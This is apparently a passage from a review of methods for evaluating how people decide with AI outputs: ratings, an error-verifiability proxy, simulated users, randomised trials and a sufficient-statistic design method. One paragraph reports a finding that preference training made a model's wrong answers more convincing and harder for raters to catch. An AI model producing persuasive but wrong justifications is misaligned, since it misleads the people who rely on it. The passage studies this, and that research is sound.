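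Grouping also means that the ideal user sees only which group a review belongs to, while real participants read the whole text. A careful reader could therefore beat the supposed upper limit. Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the grouped inputs too, but participants in the experiments they reanalysed had read the original reviews. For X-rays, the recommendation would mean showing a radiologist something like a composite of several patients' images, which is probably not the task researchers want to study.

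The companion paper instead uses a predictive model to estimate the probability of each state, and compares results from linear regression, gradient boosting and neural networks. This avoids fixed groups, but a weak predictive model will still underestimate what an ideal user could achieve.

Users may also know things that the data omit. A doctor can see that a patient looks ill even if no record mentions it. Guo and colleagues test for such private information by giving the ideal user people's decisions in addition to the recorded inputs. If this raises the payoff, the decisions must contain information that the inputs lack, and the higher payoff becomes the benchmark. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a similar comparison and suggests using explanations to point people to signals that the AI's predictions reflect but their own decisions do not.

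The test can miss private information that does not affect what people do. In the running example without checking, a user who can tell 60% answers from 75% answers rejects both, so their decisions don't show this ability. Asking people for probabilities would show it, if they report them honestly.

The comparison can also suggest that people have private information when they have none. If grouping has discarded an informative phrase from a review, people who noticed it will seem to know something that the review did not contain. Before concluding that users have knowledge of their own, a researcher should check whether their apparent advantage shrinks as the groups become finer or the predictive model improves.

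## Comparing ratings, proxies, simulated users and trials

Comparing people with an ideal user requires known payoffs, recorded outcomes and an estimate of what the ideal user would earn. Most evaluations of AI outputs are simpler. Evaluators ask people to rate an output, have language models judge it or simulate its users, or count how often people make correct decisions using it. These methods measure different things and make different assumptions about users, so they can give conflicting results for the same output. For someone designing an AI system, the main test of each method is how well it predicts what people will do.

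### Ratings

Ratings need only a questionnaire, but they assume that users can tell what an output did for them. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire on how predictable a system seems to its users. They began with 60 candidate statements and reduced them to six through expert reviews, interviews and a test with 200 people. Users rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and the score is the average. Answers to the six statements were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

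Consistent answers can still be wrong about the system. In another study, 200 people saw 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. The program added up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes with phrases such as "wasn't good". Some participants also saw a heatmap or bar chart of how much each word had counted. For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the program's scores.

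People who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than people who saw bar charts did, although both displays contained the same information and neither made people's predictions more accurate. Noise made the predictions much less accurate, but the ratings did not detectably fall. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.05.

Schuff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ratings predict accuracy, because the two were moderately associated in a statistical model that also included trust, time taken and several other factors. In the same model, people who trusted the system more made less accurate predictions. The rating may therefore be informative when comparing people with equal trust, but by itself it is almost useless for judging how well someone can predict the system.

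The ratings worked better in the earlier test, in which a fictional program sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. In that test, the ratings differed clearly between more and less predictable versions of the program. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people who read restaurant reviews have their own sense of whether a sentence is positive, and mistake that sense for knowledge of the program. Users of AI answers on familiar topics could easily make the same mistake.

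Helpfulness ratings can also differ from what people do. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

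| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but the differences in how often they used the verdict were not significant. (A doctoral thesis, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this study, so the two are not separate evidence.)

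The participants may still have been right that the explanations helped. Many used them as summaries of the evidence, which saved some reading, much as the relation display did in the experiment with medical questions. A rating of "helpful" doesn't distinguish between saving effort and improving a decision.

Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 between trusting the AI and using its verdicts across all participants, but a negative correlation within each of the three groups. These figures are very hard to reconcile because the groups did not differ significantly in either trust or use of the AI, so one set is probably wrong.

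### A proxy: error verifiability

A proxy is a measure that is easier to obtain than people's decisions and is meant to predict them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose one called error verifiability, which measures whether an AI's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater judges whether an answer is right from the answer alone, and a rater then judges it with the justification. Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the judgement from the answer alone is correct, and c_j be 1 if the judgement with the justification is correct. The score is

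v_bal = ¼ Σ_{g,k} Pr(c_j = 1 | G = g, c₀ = k),

where g and k each take the values 0 and 1. It is the average accuracy over four groups of answers: right and wrong ones, each divided into those that the rater judged correctly without the justification and those that the rater misjudged.

Giving the four groups equal weight prevents a rater from scoring high by accepting every answer. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a rater who does this is correct 90% of the time but gets a v_bal of only 0.5.

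The equal weights also mean that v_bal does not measure the user's payoff. Suppose a trusting style of justification leads readers to accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while a cautious style leads them to accept 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If these rates are the same whatever the rater thought beforehand, both styles score 0.7. With the running example's payoffs and no option to check, when 75% of answers are right, the user gets an average of 0.275 per answer with the cautious style and 0.175 with the trusting one. When 95% are right, the user gets 0.455 with the cautious style and 0.755 with the trusting one.

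Because collecting human judgements at scale is expensive, Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters. They compared the models with 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them. Agreement between the models and the students was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.48 without justifications and 0.50 with them. This is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Zhu and colleagues call it high.

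The justifications did not noticeably help the students, who were correct 83.6% of the time without them and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. The validation did not test whether people and language models would rank AI systems in the same order, or whether they agree on factual questions, which make up three of the five benchmarks.

The chosen raters create a further problem. Zhu and colleagues let the models reason before judging an answer alone, but not before judging it with a justification, because this matched the students best. If a rater ignores the justification and makes a new judgement, independent of the first and correct 80% of the time, the score is 0.8 even though the justification contributed nothing. A rater that repeated its first judgement would score 0.5. Comparing the scores of different justifications from the same raters is therefore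 more informative than the scores themselves.

Across seven models and five benchmarks, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters were worse at spotting their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed two model families through training. On school maths problems, one model's accuracy rose by 56 percentage points while v_bal changed little. Training on human preferences reduced the rate at which raters caught this model's more deceptive errors from 72% to 60%. These were the errors raters had missed when they saw only the answer.

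Zhu and colleagues suspect that such training makes wrong answers more convincing. This is plausible, but a better model also solves the easy problems, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. It also makes few mistakes. If it answers 95% of 200 questions correctly, only ten wrong answers determine half of its score.

The attempts to raise v_bal gave clearer results. Rewriting justifications in a simpler or more structured style had inconsistent effects, and lowered v_bal by up to 0.08 on the school maths problems. Adding hedges to the answers in which the model was least confident usually raised v_bal by less than 0.02. Comparing an answer with several alternatives and pointing out disagreements raised it by 0.02 to 0.08 in maths, but did not consistently raise it on factual questions. Having a stronger model check each claim and mark the errors raised it by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual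 questions.

A rewritten justification is a garbling of the original, meaning that it contains no information the original lacks. By Blackwell's theorem, it can therefore help only readers who have trouble with the original. A comparison with other answers or an outside check does add information.

### Simulated users

A language model can also simulate the person who acts on an AI's output. In 2024, Band and colleagues used a simulated reader to train a model to state its confidence within long responses. The reader used each response to forecast the answers to related questions, and a proper scoring rule turned the forecasts into a reward. In an evaluation, people also made better-calibrated forecasts from the trained model's responses. Such training depends on the simulated reader resembling a real one.

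*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested this resemblance on 9,831 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. Five language models predicted what people chose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what people had done.

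Step-by-step reasoning slightly improved the correlation between the models' predictions and human choices, but it increased the average squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it. This is probably because reasoning led the models to predict that nearly everyone would choose the same gamble, while real people often disagree.

Simulated users can seem realistic despite this. Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer someone's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. An evaluator who finds a simulated conversation convincing may therefore share the model's mistake, so the only adequate test is to compare simulated decisions with recorded ones.

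An overly rational simulated user can bias an evaluation in either direction. When checking is an option, a simulated user that always best-responds earns 0.50 with the two badges and 0.45 without them. A logit user with precision 1 earns 0.27 with them and 0.15 without them. The simulation therefore overestimates how much this user earns but underestimates how much the badges help (0.05 instead of 0.12), because they steer a noisy user away from the worst mistakes.

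Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current models may be better at predicting people's choices between gambles. But more reasoning alone does not seem to be enough. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models brought little or no consistent improvement in simulating users from their past behaviour. The models often gave generic justifications instead of working out what a particular user had in mind.

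Simulated users may also resemble each other too much. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of language models were more cooperative and more homogeneous than human society. This finding concerns the models' own behaviour, not their predictions about people, but it still applies when an evaluator puts a model in the user's place without asking it to predict what a person would do. Models in Chu and Huang's benchmark also bought many needless tests, which is another reason to avoid using them this way.

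### Trials with people

A trial assigns people at random to different outputs and records what they decide. It needs no theory of how they think, but its results apply only to similar people, tasks and stakes.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

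| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. The table supports only part of this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and false trust was highest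 among people who saw no explanation.

The sample is also too small to rank the explanations. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points, even if we treat every judgement as independent. The apparent advantage of two-sided explanations over the answer alone (46.9% against 54.2%) is only about one standard error.

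None of the explanations made participants' judgement good enough for the user in the running example. Even with arguments on both sides, 41% of accepted answers were wrong, about twice the 20% this user can tolerate. If this user couldn't check the answers, rejecting them all would be better than following these judgements.

The trial also recorded whether participants thought each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated one-sided arguments as helpful most often, in 83% of cases, even though a different model had written these after the answer was produced. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they did not. However, they judged the answer correctly less often, 56% of the time compared with 67%. Being convinced may have caused the favourable rating, or the reverse, but either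 way a favourable rating was not a sign of good judgement.

A much larger trial by Bean and colleagues, first released in 2025, compared several methods on the same task. About 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical situations, named conditions that might explain them and decided what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked. When the chatbots were given the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care.

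Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. An exam question contains all the relevant facts, but a real user has to decide which symptoms to mention and which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe. The simulated patients had to make these decisions too, so the fact that their conversations didn't predict the results is stronger evidence against simulation than anything in the gambling data.

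### Predicting the results of untested designs

Trials are expensive, and each one covers only a few designs. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a method for predicting how people will do with untested designs. It applies when each case needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a statement is true, and an AI provides a calibrated probability that the answer is yes.

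The method rests on one curve, V(x), which is the share of correct decisions among people who are told x. The AI deciding alone would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). For each case, the designer can therefore achieve an accuracy of

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

by letting either the person or the AI decide. The curve is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the designer needs to know nothing else about people's beliefs, biases or effort to find the best design. An ideal user's V(x) is never below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always follow the AI. Automating a decision can therefore raise accuracy only if users are bounded.

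The curve's shape also determines whether to give people the exact figure. If the AI combines equal numbers of cases at x₁ and x₂ and reports only the average, people's accuracy is V((x₁ + x₂)/2). If V is convex, this is never higher than the average of V(x₁) and V(x₂), so giving the exact figure is at least as good. If V is concave, perhaps because people stop trying when the AI is confident, a vaguer figure can be better.

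Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in July 2024 with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned money for accuracy. When the probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was 81%, they were right 79% of the time, slightly less than if they had followed the AI. In general, people did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69% and worse outside that range. The estimated curve was approximately convex.

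The best design is therefore to let the AI decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the remaining cases with the exact figure. That September, the researchers tested this design and four others on 2,000 new people:

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
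| AI if confident, otherwise people | Average for the group of cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

No prediction was wrong by more than 1.6 percentage points. The curve also did better than a common alternative, which uses people's unaided accuracy to predict their accuracy with help. For cases the AI rated as likely to be false, the alternative predicted 61%, the curve predicted 73%, and the actual figure was 73%.

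Differences in accuracy between designs are harder to predict than the accuracy of a single design. From the original data, the method predicted that showing people the AI's exact probability would raise their accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but the actual increase was only 3.5 points. A joint test of all five predictions also found that they differed significantly from the observed results (p = 0.01), although predictions from a curve re-estimated on the new participants did not.

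Accuracy also doesn't measure the effort people spend. The two designs with automation were almost equally accurate, but average human time per statement was 20 seconds when people saw the exact probability and 16 seconds when they saw only the average. Without automation, it was 45 seconds. A designer who values people's time might therefore prefer to automate the cases where the AI is confident and show no individual probabilities for the rest.

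### The assumption behind the method

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the AI's message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys, so neither the wording nor the mix of cases behind the figure matters. Under this assumption, people told "70%" do equally well whether the AI estimated 70% for every case or 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half.

This fails if the same cases are easy for people and the AI. In the extreme case, both have identical information and the AI reports 50% for every case. People are then right half the time if that information leaves every case uncertain, but every time if it settles every case and the AI is reporting only its average prediction. The experiment showed a mild version of this problem. People without individual AI predictions did better than the curve implied, probably because they were better at the cases where the AI's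 predictions would have been confident.

The assumption is least plausible for AI answers that come with reasons. A written explanation can affect decisions through its wording and may repeat evidence the user has already seen. The method would then need a separate curve for each kind of explanation, and would lose much of its advantage over ordinary trials.

A curve also depends on the people who produced it. Using a more detailed model, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants overweighted their own information more than they underweighted the AI's. Correcting the first error would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the second by only 0.1. In the updating formula from earlier, their weights were about 1.6 on their own judgement and 0.8 on the AI's. An earlier study of radiologists found weights of 0.87 and 0.26, so those experts mainly underrated the AI.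 The curve V alone cannot separate these two errors, so it can show that a decision should go to the AI, but not what training would help people make that decision themselves.

If the curve stays the same, predicting results with a different AI requires only the new AI's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues made these predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. The design predicted to be best still gives people 13.9% of cases but raises accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with Sol's help, the predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone. These predictions use people's behaviour in 2024. If the statements on which Sol is still uncertain are also harder for people, even the small predicted gain from human judgement is too high.

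### The five methods side by side

| Method | What it measures | User it assumes | Data needed | How well it predicts real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How helpful, predictable or trustworthy an output seems | Someone whose impressions match the effect on their decisions | A questionnaire | Poorly. Explanations raised helpfulness ratings with no detected effect on use of the AI's verdict |
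| Error verifiability | Whether raters can tell right answers from wrong ones with a justification | Someone who judges as the rater does | Known answers and raters, usually language models | Moderate agreement with 19 students in maths, with no human test on factual questions |
| Simulated users | What a language model does in the user's place | Someone who chooses as the model does | A task description, and human decisions to test the simulation | Moderately for gambles, but simulated patients did not predict the failures of real chatbot users |
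| Trials | What people decide with each output | Someone like the participants, with similar stakes | Random assignment, known answers and enough participants | Directly for the designs tested, less certainly for other people and tasks |
| Sufficient statistic | People's accuracy at each level of AI confidence | Anyone whose accuracy depends only on the probability conveyed | Many human decisions with known answers, and a calibrated AI | Within 1.6 percentage points for five designs, though it overestimated the benefit of AI help |
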